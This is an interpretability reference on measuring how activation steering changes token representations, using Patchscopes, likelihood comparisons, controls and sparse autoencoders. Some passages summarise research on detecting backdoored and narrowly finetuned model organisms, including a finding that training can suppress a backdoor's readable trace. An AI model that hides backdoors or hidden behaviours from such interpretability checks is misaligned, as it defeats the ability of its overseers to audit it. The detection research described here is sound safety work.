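Models store the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, and *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) notes that this makes it possible to steer only some of the positions. The model processes the first part of the text with steering and the rest without it. The effects of steering each part alone needn't add up to the effect of steering everywhere, because the layers don't respond linearly.

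The attention-only run is the most informative for this purpose. It does not add αv to "party", so that term drops out of the formula above, and any change in the token's vector comes from the outputs of layers 11 to 20. In the GPT-2-XL example, αv was not added to "dogs" either.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) steered a single token while Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet. The token was the line break after the first line, which ends in "grab it". A trained interpreter's description of that token suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference at the line break only. When the steering was strong enough, it succeeded about half the time, and "mouse"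 and "house" became the most common endings. Nothing was added directly to the later words, so the change could reach them only through attention.

Attention scores determine which earlier tokens a token draws on, and attention values determine what information it takes from them. Cheng and colleagues steered three models towards or away from refusing requests. When they froze all attention scores at their unsteered levels, steering lost only about 9% of its effect on average. When they froze the values instead, it lost 64%. If wedding vectors work the same way, "party" draws on mostly the same words after steering but takes different information from them. The researchers tested only refusal, and they warn that some of their findings may be specific to it.

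### A changed representation or a changed interpreter?

The procedure above steers only the source run. One could also ask the steered model directly to describe its internal state, but then steering affects both the vector being read and the model that describes it. This reference proposes a two-by-two design to separate these effects, but no published study has tested it in this form.

| Source run | Interpreter | What the reading reflects |
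|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Unsteered | The ordinary reading of "party" |
| Steered | Unsteered | A changed vector, described by an unchanged model |
| Unsteered | Steered | An unchanged vector, described by a changed model |
| Steered | Steered | Both changes at once |

If only the steered source produces readings about weddings, the vector at "party" has changed in a way that an ordinary model can decode. If a steered interpreter describes even the unsteered "party" as a wedding reception, it tends to bring up weddings regardless of what it reads. Both effects can be present, and steering the source and the interpreter together may have a larger effect than the two separate effects combined, for example because a steered interpreter can decode faint traces of weddings that an ordinary one can't.

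Steering should apply to every token in the target prompt except the placeholder. The patch goes in at layer 3 and the steering at layer 10, so steering the placeholder too would add αv to the patched vector, and the source would no longer be unsteered.

*Represented but misread* (2026) uses a similar idea to compare two checkpoints, or saved versions, of a model. It runs one checkpoint on a prompt, stores the residual stream after a chosen layer, and puts the stored vectors into the other checkpoint at selected positions, such as only the tokens of a text or only those of the question about it. This separates how a checkpoint represents the text from how it processes what follows. According to the paper's subtitle, post-training changes how models "read out what they represent", and steering could do the same.

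Experiments on introspection often steer the source and the interpreter together. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) adds vectors for 500 concepts to Gemma 3 27B and tests whether the model can report them. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) similarly asks Llama 3.1 8B "What concepts are you currently thinking about?" while steering both the question and every word of the answer. If a model steered towards weddings answers "weddings", the answer is as ambiguous as the bride sentence, because steering may only have made the word more likely.

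### Controls

Even with an unsteered interpreter, something other than the wedding content of v could change the reading. The table lists runs that help rule out other causes, and the readings to expect if the effect is specific to weddings.

| Source run | Expected reading of "party" |
|---|---|
| No steering | Social gathering |
| Zero vector in place of v | Exactly the same as without steering |
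| Matched random vector | Much the same as without steering |
| Unrelated steering vector, such as one for football | Perhaps changed, but not towards weddings |
| Reversed sign, −αv | No wedding |
| Several values of α | More about weddings as α grows |

The zero vector only tests the code. It goes through the same steering function as v, so any change it causes is a bug.

A random vector of matched length tests whether any push of the same size would have the same effect. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) draws random directions uniformly and scales them to the length of the steering intervention. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such a direction is almost certainly nearly orthogonal to v. Drawing several is sensible, since a single one could have an unusual effect by chance. Lengths that match at layer 10 may not match at layer 20, because the layers between may amplify one push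 more than the other. This matters because a vector's length can affect its reading.

An unrelated steering vector is often a harder test than a random one. In one comparison in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a vector for a different task, scaled to the same length, had a larger effect (0.665) than the vector meant for the task (0.544). Testing only a random vector might not have revealed this.

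Zhao found something similar with personas. On the final-layer score for concise writing, the concise persona's vector reached 0.124, a sceptical persona's 0.121, an honest persona's 0.116 and a random direction 0.103. Zhao writes that other personas' vectors retained 94 to 99% of the matching vector's effect. But that figure compares raw scores, and on the final-layer score even the random direction would retain 83%. Measured from the random direction's score, the honest vector had 62% of the concise vector's effect and the sceptical one 86%. Much of the effect therefore wasn't specific to conciseness, and Zhao suggests that the persona vectors share a component because they all come from descriptions. A wedding vector could likewise contain a general component for celebrations, which a birthday vector would test for better than a football vector.

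Reversing the vector's sign should remove the wedding content but won't necessarily produce its opposite, and it isn't clear what the opposite of a wedding would be. The effects of v and −v also aren't mirror images after several layers. In Zhao's results, the shift at the last layer had a similarity to the vector of 0.18 after normal steering and −0.07 after reversed steering.

Testing several steering strengths is necessary because a strong reading can come from a run in which the model's output has broken down. As Zhao raised the strength from 0.1 to 1.5, the persona's characters kept rising in the final layer's ranking of the vocabulary, from an average of 1,684th to 274th. But the average response shrank from 209 characters to 42, and at high strengths the text became fragmentary or empty. Choosing by rank alone would have meant using the strength at which the model had stopped writing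 properly. It is better to read "party" at strengths where the steered model can still write a normal sentence about it.

### The closest published experiments

Chen and colleagues compared SelfIE readings before and after changing a model's weights, rather than steering it. They read harmful knowledge in a chat model's representations, trained one layer to remove it, and found it mostly gone from the readings afterwards. But the training signal was based on SelfIE's readings, so one would expect cleaner readings even if some of the knowledge remained. If the edited model also interpreted its own vectors, as is usual with SelfIE, the comparison can't show whether the representations changed or only the model's interpretation of them. After the edit, prompt injections (instructions hidden in the input) also elicited harmful responses much less often, which is better evidence that the edit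 affected the model.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* trains decoder models to describe another model's activations. When given activations from a steered Llama model, the decoders named the injected concept much more often than the steered model itself did when asked, even though they saw no steered activations in training. This suggests that the activations contained information about the concept that the model's own answers often didn't reveal.

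The closest match to the paired procedure uses the logit lens. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a fixed first exchange and steered layers 21 to 42 towards a concept while the model processed that exchange. They then removed the steering and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. They applied the lens to every layer at the position right after "The answer is", with and without the earlier steering. Since the steering was off by then, the concept could reach this token only through attention.

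The two sets of readings were similar until about layer 48. Around layer 60, the lens gave "yes" a probability close to 100% after an injection, but this fell sharply in the last two or three layers. When the prompt included a text explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability of "yes" in the model's output was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. Without that text, the figures were 0.3% and 0.2%. An experiment that measured only the output would have missed most of the effect. Random noise of the same length produced almost no shift towards "yes".

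Some of the shift may reflect general uncertainty. Answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, and under some prompts they shifted more than the answer to the question about injection. But the model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the most successful of 24 prompts, it nearly always recognised "programming" and never recognised "cats" or "bread", which noise alone wouldn't explain. These readings show what the model was about to answer at that position, but not whether steering had changed the meaning of any word in the first exchange. A reading of "party" would test that.

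## What do open-ended continuations and token likelihoods each show?

Researchers can get a reading of "party" in two ways. They can let the interpreter write freely after the patch, which gives an open-ended continuation, or they can look up the probabilities it gives to particular next tokens before it writes anything. The interpreter writes by drawing tokens from those probabilities, but the two methods can still suggest different conclusions.

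Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, found an example in ordinary steered text, without any patching. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards myopia, meaning a preference for immediate rewards. Their prompt offered a new car now or a better one in a year, and ended with "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". The steered model continued with "latter option" and chose to wait, so the steering seemed to have failed. The next-token probabilities give a different picture:

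| Run | "latter" | "immediate" |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.307 | about 0.004 at most |
| Steered | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Steering moved "immediate" from outside the ten most likely tokens into a tie for first place, so another random draw could have produced the opposite answer.

### What free text can find

Early-layer readings of "Alexander the Great" included Great Britain and the Great Depression, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out would not have been obvious choices in advance for someone training a classifier. Any fixed list of candidate words can likewise leave out something nobody expected. If a wedding vector also made the party more religious or more expensive, comparing "wedding" with "birthday" wouldn't reveal it, but a free description might.

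However, a single continuation is only one sample. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, removes the randomness but also discards most of the information. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), which studies how much training text can be extracted from a model, notes that greedy decoding gives only one bit of information, whether or not the text appears. Sampling can find text that greedy decoding misses.

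It is therefore better to draw several continuations per vector, with the same settings for the steered and unsteered states. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) draws four at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens somewhat more than the model's own probabilities do. It then computes two hit rates: the share of samples that contain a target word, and the share of vectors with at least one such sample. Single words must match exactly, so "dancer" doesn't count as "dance".

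Unlike the rate per sample, the "at least one" rate grows with the number of samples. If each continuation has a 6% chance of mentioning a wedding, a set of four will include at least one mention 22% of the time, and a set of twenty will 71% of the time.

Drawing more samples also reduces uncertainty about only one vector. A hundred continuations for "party" in one sentence show quite precisely how the interpreter reads that vector, but they are still only one case of the wedding vector's effect. Studying its effect on words in general requires many source sentences.

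### Judging without knowing the answer

Counting words like "wedding" and "bride" is simple and easy to repeat, but it misses descriptions such as "two families celebrate as the couple exchange rings". A human reader or another language model would catch that description, but either one has a lot of freedom in how to judge the text.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), a judge model receives lists of tokens that a Patchscope produced at several scalings of a vector. The judge picks the scaling with the most coherent list and returns only the tokens that fit together. This is a sensible way to find a theme worth testing, but it would be a biased measure of the theme's strength, because the judge discards tokens that don't fit the theme. A judge with the same instructions might also find a theme in the readings of a random vector, so those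 readings should go through the same process. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which concerns automatic explanations of feature directions, states in its subtitle that "pipeline choices dominate" the variance in scores.

Blinding limits this freedom. In *Before and After Temperature* (2026), a study of creative writing by language models, three human raters ranked texts without knowing the temperature used to generate each one. Two judge models also ranked the texts, and the researchers shuffled the order in which the models saw them for every prompt.

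For "party", the judge could receive three unlabelled readings in random order and pick the one that is most about weddings. The readings would come from the unsteered state, the steered state and a run with a matched random vector. If the wedding vector made no difference, the judge would pick the steered reading about a third of the time. Researchers should choose the judge's question before they see any readings. They should also keep a separate count of replies that ignore the prompt or describe the placeholder, since leaving these out could hide a steering strength at which the readings break down.

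### Which words depend on the vector?

Even a good judge can't tell from the text alone which parts of a description come from the vector, because the interpreter bases each new word on the words it has already written as well as on the patch. Chen and colleagues give the example "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The vector might contain all of this, or only the mountain, in which case the interpreter added what language models tend to write about Mount Everest.

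To separate the two cases, Chen and colleagues compute their relevancy score for each word, keeping the target prompt and all the earlier words the same in the patched and unpatched runs:

relevancy(tᵢ) = p(tᵢ | prompt, earlier words, patch) − p(tᵢ | prompt, earlier words)

Here tᵢ is the i-th token of the description. The second term comes from a run in which the placeholder keeps its ordinary representation but the earlier words of the description are already in place. With invented probabilities, the example could look like this:

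| Word | With patch | Without patch | Relevancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mount" | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| "Everest" | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| "popular" | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| "tourist" | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| "attraction" | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

Hardly anything in the prompt suggests a mountain, so "Mount" depends on the patch. "Everest" is already fairly likely after "Mount", but the patch makes it nearly certain. Once both words are in the text, the interpreter would write about tourists with or without the vector.

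A low score doesn't prove that the vector lacks the information. Even if the vector did contain something about tourism, the words "Mount Everest" could already make "tourist" so likely that the vector adds little. A high score is also less specific than it looks, because the baseline is an ordinary placeholder, and almost any vector from a sentence about a party would raise the probability of "party" above that baseline.

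For steering, a more useful baseline is the unsteered state. One would feed the interpreter's text for hₛ back in with h patched instead, then subtract each token's likelihood under h from its likelihood under hₛ. In "reception held after a wedding", a high score for "wedding" would then mean that the word depends on what steering changed. This is a suggested variant, and Chen and colleagues did not test it.

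### Comparing two candidates

The relevancy score only covers words that the interpreter happened to write. A likelihood comparison starts from words that the researcher chooses. For candidates A and B under the same target prompt:

D(h) = log p(A) − log p(B)

Both probabilities come from the run with h patched in. The effect of steering is the change in this quantity:

steering effect = D(hₛ) − D(h)

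The logarithm makes D simpler than it looks. Softmax raises e to the power of each token's score z and divides by the sum over the whole vocabulary. So log p(A) is A's score minus the logarithm of that sum, and log p(B) is B's score minus the same amount. As *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) shows, the shared term cancels:

D(h) = z(A) − z(B)

Anything that raises both scores equally leaves D unchanged. If steering only made the interpreter more likely to name some kind of celebration, the comparison between "wedding" and "birthday" would not change.

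Suppose the target prompt is "x was held to celebrate a" and the vectors come from the earlier runs on "Everyone was talking about the party". All the numbers are invented.

| Source run | p(wedding) | p(birthday) | D | Change in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.02 | 0.10 | −1.61 | |
| Wedding vector | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.29 | 1.32 |
| Matched random vector | 0.03 | 0.09 | −1.10 | 0.51 |

The changes are measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A change of 1.32 nats means the odds of "wedding" against "birthday" grew by a factor of 3.75. The random vector accounts for 0.51 nats, so the net effect is 0.81 nats, or a factor of 2.25.

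If "birthday" is the most likely next word in all three runs, a greedy continuation begins with "birthday" each time and shows no change. Sampling would reveal the difference, but it takes roughly 370 samples per vector to reliably tell a 6% rate from a 2% rate, while comparing likelihoods takes one run per vector. In the myopia example, the likelihood comparison shows a shift of more than 4 nats from "latter" towards "immediate", even though the text's conclusion didn't change.

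The random vector matters because damage alone can raise D. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that damage to a model tends to flatten its probabilities, which lowers the probability of the most likely token the most. In the example, if a vector were so damaged that the interpreter gave both words equal probability, D would be 0. That would be a shift of 1.61 nats towards "wedding", more than the wedding vector produced.

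Reporting each candidate separately is therefore useful. The wedding vector raises the log-probability of "wedding" by 1.10 nats and lowers that of "birthday" by 0.22, whereas general damage to the model would more likely have lowered both. Pres and colleagues found a case where both fell when they scored finished continuations that did or did not match a target behaviour. Their myopia vector made the myopic continuations slightly less likely and reduced the likelihood of the farsighted ones more, so the difference moved in the intended direction even though the intended behaviour became less likely.

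Changes in raw probability depend heavily on the starting point, though they are easier to explain than changes in nats. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The choice of metric can therefore change a study's conclusions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL and measured how strongly the effects concentrate on the last token of a sentence's subject. The resulting ratio was 4.33 with probabilities and 1.22 with score differences.

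When a token is already nearly certain, its log-probability barely changes as it becomes more likely. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) notes that going from 99% to 99.9999% adds only 0.01 nats, and prefers log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which rise by 9.2 nats in the same case. Log-odds are useful when "wedding" has no obvious alternative, because they compare it with all other tokens together.

The probabilities should also be computed before any temperature is applied. Temperature scaling divides every score by the temperature, so at 0.7 the shift of 1.32 nats would become 1.89 even if the vector stayed the same.

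### Where the candidates can mislead

In the steered run, "wedding" and "birthday" together have a probability of only 0.14. The remaining 0.86 belongs to words that the comparison ignores, some of which may mean the same as "wedding" or "birthday". *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't one of the options. In the same way, "marriage" could take probability from "wedding".

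*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that probability outside the candidates can't change which candidate wins if it is smaller than the gap between the top two. The example is far from meeting this condition, with 0.86 outside the candidates and a gap of 0.02. One remedy is to add up the probabilities of several synonyms for each candidate before taking logarithms.

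Subtracting D(h) already removes part of the problem, because if "wedding" is an unusual word after this prompt, its probability is lower in both runs. Holtzman and colleagues use a similar correction, dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral phrase. One can also recalibrate the scores against the interpreter's prior. But neither correction helps if steering moves probability from one synonym to another.

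The first token may not identify a candidate. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, point out that "black hole" and "black coffee" begin with the same token. The first token can also be ambiguous because chat models may start with a preamble. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which someone looking only at the first token would record as A. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores heavily misrepresent the answers chat models give in text.

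Cappelletti and colleagues reduced the problem by writing the start of the model's reply, so that the next token had to be the answer. This raised the measured accuracy of Gemma-2-9B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 33.9% to 72.1%, though other models gained much less. A target prompt that ends in "to celebrate a" and SelfIE's ready-made opening also lead straight to the answer.

The probability of a candidate with several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Longer phrases tend to come out less likely, so a common correction is to average the log-probabilities per token, but this can overcorrect. If "baby" has a probability of 0.06 and "shower" follows it with 0.9, the full phrase has 0.054, slightly less than a one-token candidate with 0.06. The average per token puts "baby shower" far ahead (−1.46 against −2.81) because "shower"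 is so likely after "baby". In Holtzman and colleagues' tests with the largest GPT-3 model, averaging raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, a test of story endings, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on easy science questions. For a before-and-after comparison, unaveraged log-probabilities are usually better, since a fixed penalty for length cancels in the subtraction.

If the target prompt lists the options, as in SelfIE's choice between "open" and "closed", their order matters too. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks with the options in different orders. Answers changed mostly where the two leading options were close in probability, which is also where a small steering effect is most likely to change the answer. If the interpreter can't decode a steered state, it might default to the first option, and this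 would look like an effect of steering.

Randomising the order of the options protects an average over many vectors from order effects, but the result for a single vector can still depend on the order used. Researchers can address this by running both orders and averaging the two values of D. Ok and colleagues tested essentially this method, multiplying each option's probability under one order by its probability under the reverse order. This removed about a third of the cases in which answers changed with the order, though in some of these the answer became consistent but wrong.

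Even after these corrections, the shift in nats describes only how one interpreter chooses between two words after one prompt. It doesn't measure meaning, so the steered "party" isn't 3.75 times as much a wedding as the unsteered one. A different prompt, layer or scaling of the vector could give another value, though the entropy of the interpreter's output can help in choosing the scaling. Equal shifts can also differ in practical importance. If D had gone from −8 to −6.68, the change would again be 1.32 nats, but "birthday" would still be about 800 times as likely as "wedding".

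### Propose with text, test with likelihoods

Free text can suggest what changed, and likelihoods can test it with much less noise. A study of steered tokens could combine them as follows:

1. Divide the source sentences into two sets.
2. On the first set, sample continuations for the unsteered state, the steered state and runs with matched random vectors. Have a blinded judge list the concepts that appear more often after steering.
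3. Turn each concept into a pair of candidates, with synonyms. Fix the target prompt, the layers and the expected direction of the shift.
4. On the second set, compute the change in D for every sentence, again with random and unrelated vectors as controls.
5. Report the average net shift, how much it varies between sentences, and the probabilities of the individual candidates.

The two sets must be separate because the first set's readings vary by chance. If "wedding" is on the list partly because it happened to come up often in that set, testing it on the same readings would seem to confirm it. The number of candidates also matters, because with twenty of them and a 5% threshold, about one would pass even if none reflected a real effect.

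*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) uses a similar division of labour to describe how two collections of texts differ. GPT-3 proposes 60 hypotheses based on samples from both, and a second model checks them against individual texts. The researchers had to prevent GPT-3 from combining two claims in one hypothesis, because the second model could not test them separately. A concept like "an expensive wedding" likewise needs one pair of candidates for the cost and another for the occasion.

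A failed test doesn't show that steering left the token unchanged, since the list of candidates may not have included the right concept. When Gong and colleagues separated proposing candidates from scoring them in their own method, missing candidates were a major bottleneck.

The two forms of reading may also disagree because their prompts differ. Pres and colleagues steered a model towards accepting changes to itself and asked whether it authorised a more formal tone. The model chose "yes" when the prompt listed "yes" and "no" as options, but without the options it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. So if "wedding" gains probability in a likelihood comparison but never appears in the descriptions, it makes sense to repeat the comparison with the target prompt that produced the descriptions.

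## What have readings of steering vectors and activation differences found?

Researchers have read several vectors that they also used for steering. Some are ordinary steering vectors, and others are average differences between two models' activations. None is a steered state, so reading them gives only indirect evidence of what steering does to a token.

### Reading what finetuning changed

The most detailed study of this kind is *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. In it, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) look at finetuning, which continues a model's training on new data and so changes its weights. They used 33 "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known, unusual property. These came from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

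- Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes.
- Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which also made them misbehave on other topics.
- Six played a guessing game in which they hid a word such as "gold" and gave hints.
- One had trained on sequences of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

The researchers wanted to know whether the training topic would leave a trace on text that has nothing to do with it. The procedure was:

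1. Run the original and the finetuned model on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the original model's vector from the finetuned model's vector at each of the first five tokens.
3. Average these differences over all the texts, separately for each position.
4. Scale the average difference and patch it into the token identity prompt, with the finetuned model as interpreter.
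5. In a separate test, add the scaled average difference to every token while the finetuned model answers 20 everyday prompts.

In symbols, the vector for position j is

δ̄(j) = mean over texts of [h_finetuned(j) − h_original(j)]

Here are three examples:

| Finetuning topic | Among the top Patchscope tokens | From a steered answer |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about cakes | "Culinary", "masterful" | "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method" |
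| Risky financial advice | "stocks", "options", "investments" | "High-growth stocks help you earn big" |
| Preference for cats | "cat", "tiger", "kitty" | "here is a cozy cat coffee" |

The last answer was supposed to be a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The token lists also contain noise. In the cake example, "Culinary" had a probability of 52%, but the Korean word for "you" came second with 40%.

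To measure this across all the models, a judge model that knew the training objective marked each of the top 20 tokens as relevant or not. At the best of the five positions, it marked between 20% and 80% as relevant, depending on the type of organism and the model. Three judge models agreed only moderately, and the one used for the main results marked the most tokens as relevant, but all three found far more relevant tokens in the differences than in the baselines.

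The baselines were average activations from the original model and from the finetuned model, without any subtraction. They matter because the interpreter had also been trained on the topic and might have written about cakes no matter what it received. In that case, the baselines should have produced cake words too. They generally didn't, although one small Gemma model was so strongly biased after full finetuning that its unsubtracted activations were enough to reveal the topic.

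The steered answers also resembled the finetuning data much more closely than unsteered answers did, as measured by text-embedding similarity. This comparison left out the cat model, whose training data was only numbers.

Finally, the researchers tested whether an agent based on GPT-5 could describe the finetuning objective without being told the topic. They gave the agent the readings and examples of steered text. Other agents saw only ordinary answers. Some agents could also send prompts to both the original and the finetuned model.

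| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Found the broad objective | Found specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings and steered text | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Readings and steered text | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The standard for "broad objective" was low. For a model with false facts about cakes, naming the topic was enough. The 30% is therefore a better measure of how much detail an agent could recover. The agent received both the readings and the steered text, so its success doesn't show how much each contributed.

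### Why agreement between reading and steering matters

A Patchscope reading can pick up artefacts of the target prompt, and the judge that chooses the scaling looks for a coherent theme. Steered text can contain side effects of steering too strongly. These problems differ because the Patchscope puts the vector in place of one token in a list of repeated words, whereas steering adds it to every token of an ordinary conversation. There is no obvious reason why an artefact of the word list would make a model write about stocks in a conversation.

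If each test gave a wrong topic one time in five and the errors were independent, both would be wrong only one time in 25, and they would rarely give the same wrong topic. But the errors are not fully independent, because the same finetuned model processes the vector in both tests. The model might return to its training topic whenever an unusual vector disturbs it. The plain activations don't fully rule this out, since they are less unusual than a difference. A better check would be to patch and add an unrelated difference of the same length.

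Agreement also doesn't distinguish between the two explanations of the bride sentence, because a vector that only made cake words more likely could produce both "Culinary" in the Patchscope and recipes in the steered text.

The layer where a vector is easiest to read isn't necessarily the best one for steering. In two small models, Minder and colleagues repeated the tests at a quarter, half, three quarters and the full depth of the network. The share of relevant tokens rose with depth up to the last layer, but steering worked best from the middle layer. A vector near the output may be easy to read because it resembles the directions of the right words, even if adding it there does little to change what the model writes about.

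They also tested whether the finetuned models use this direction at all. On every token, they replaced the part of the finetuned model's vector that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the original model:

h̃ = h_finetuned − P(h_finetuned − h_original)

Here P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ̄. In all three models tested, the intervention made predictions of the finetuning documents worse. On ordinary text, it improved predictions in a Qwen and a Llama model. It made them slightly worse in a Gemma model, but control directions had a similar effect there. These results are stronger evidence that the direction matters to the model than a reading alone would be. They also fit the researchers' explanation that the trace is a form of overfitting. Since every finetuning document is about the same topic, constantly encoding that topic helps during training but hurts elsewhere.

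For controls, they used the difference between the original model's vectors at two randomly chosen tokens rather than random directions, most of which may have little effect on later layers. The matched random vector in the wedding example may have the same problem, so a stricter control would be a difference between two ordinary tokens, scaled to the length of the wedding vector.

### When the trace disappears

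If overfitting to a single topic causes the trace, more varied training data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues added ordinary text to a fixed set of 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding one ordinary sample for every ten documents reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts of both, no agent achieved an average grade above 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. In one Llama model, the trace fell to the baseline with the smallest amount of ordinary text, but that model also learned the false facts less well. Using fewer finetuning documents had the same drawback.

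Broader finetuning left little readable trace in activation differences. When the researchers compared base models with their chat versions, they found no clear trace of chat training, and they found only a weak trace of finetuning in vision-language models adapted to medicine, food or satellite images. But when a chat model was later finetuned on a narrow topic, that topic was still readable in the difference between it and the base model, even though the difference also included the effects of chat training.

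The method's success therefore depends heavily on how the models were made. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares output probabilities instead of activations, repeats the argument that narrowly finetuned models are unrealistically easy to detect. *How to train your model organism* (2026) complicates the overfitting explanation, because the logit lens often worked better on more capable organisms with more natural outputs. Those readings, however, used plain activations rather than activation differences. According to the subtitle of *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), interpretability "strongly depends on training methodology".

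An average activation difference from ordinary text can reveal a behaviour only if the behaviour leaves some trace there. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) show in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that a trainer can suppress this trace. They tested models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They applied the logit lens and similar tools, not a Patchscope, to the average differences. When the training also penalised a model for making the backdoor's words more likely on inputs without the trigger, those words fell far down the rankings.

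Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent detections were false. Comparing a finetuned model only with its original can't separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of training on those prompts.

### An average is easier to read than a token

The finetuning results come from activation differences averaged over 10,000 texts, and averaging can make a faint signal much clearer. Suppose the difference at one token is the sum of a part shared by all texts, with length 0.1, and a part specific to that text, with length 1 and a random direction. In the average, the shared part keeps its length of 0.1, while the specific parts mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The shared part is then ten times larger than the rest in the average, even though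 it is ten times smaller at any one token. So a clear reading of "Culinary" from δ̄ doesn't mean that cooking would appear in a reading of any single token.

In the wedding example, δ̄ corresponds to the steering vector v. The results show that an interpreter can describe this kind of vector in words, but they don't show what adding the vector does to a word like "party".

### Splitting a steering vector into features

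A label such as "cooking" treats a vector as one thing, but a steering vector made from many examples may mix a topic with a tone or a question format. Researchers have tried to separate such mixtures with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large set. For an activation a, it computes

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)
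â = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder compares a with thousands of directions and adds a bias to each result. The function σ sets all but the clearly positive results to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the remaining feature directions, each scaled by its value in f. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

In 2024, the blog post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The researchers used gradient pursuit, an algorithm that searches for a few feature directions whose weighted sum approximates a given vector. They rebuilt a refusal direction from two features, and the texts that activated these features most were related to refusal. The rebuilt direction affected the model's refusals at least as strongly as the original. When the model described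 the original direction in words, without any training for the task, it also mentioned refusing. The researchers caution that they measured safety with one judge model on 100 samples, and that using more or fewer features gave worse results.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, was harder. One of the three features was active on answers that were sometimes wrong, another on repeated phrases, and the third on multiple-choice questions after the answer. The vector came from multiple-choice questions, so part of it may encode their format. With the original vector, the model agreed that everyone should eat candy for every meal, but with the version rebuilt from the three features, it often began "Yes, I agree" and then explained why this was a bad idea.

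The feature for repeated phrases was also most active on the correct answer to 56.1% of the questions in the knowledge test MMLU, where guessing among four options would give 25%. This pattern was much weaker on another test, TruthfulQA. So a label based on a feature's most activating texts can miss part of what the feature responds to. In two Gemma models, the researchers found no small set of features that reproduced sycophancy steering at all.

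### Two ways a decomposition can mislead

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explain why the simplest approach, passing a steering vector through the encoder, gives wrong answers. Their main example is a vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. They compared its decomposition with that of a vector containing only zeros:

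| Feature | Activation for the corrigibility vector | Activation for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

A zero vector's activations come entirely from the autoencoder's bias. The steering vector gives nearly the same list of top features because it is much shorter than an ordinary activation, so the bias overwhelms it. Features 4888 and 15603 also ranked first and second for the six other behaviours the researchers tested, including refusal and sycophancy, so labels for these features would have described the autoencoder rather than any particular steering vector.

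Making the vector longer doesn't solve this. Ordinary activations share some default content c, whatever the text. If the activations for the two sides of a contrasting pair are c + p and c + n, the steering vector is

v = (c + p) − (c + n) = p − n

The default content cancels out, and scaling the steering vector v doesn't restore it. For example, ordinary activations have a large negative component along the direction of feature 4888, which a large positive bias in the encoder normally offsets. The steering vector lacks that negative component, but the encoder still adds the bias.

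A Patchscope reading of a difference has a similar problem, because the vector replaces the placeholder's whole representation without bringing any default content. An interpreter can still produce relevant words from such vectors, as the readings of finetuning differences show, but the unusual input may distort other parts of a reading that look just as plausible.

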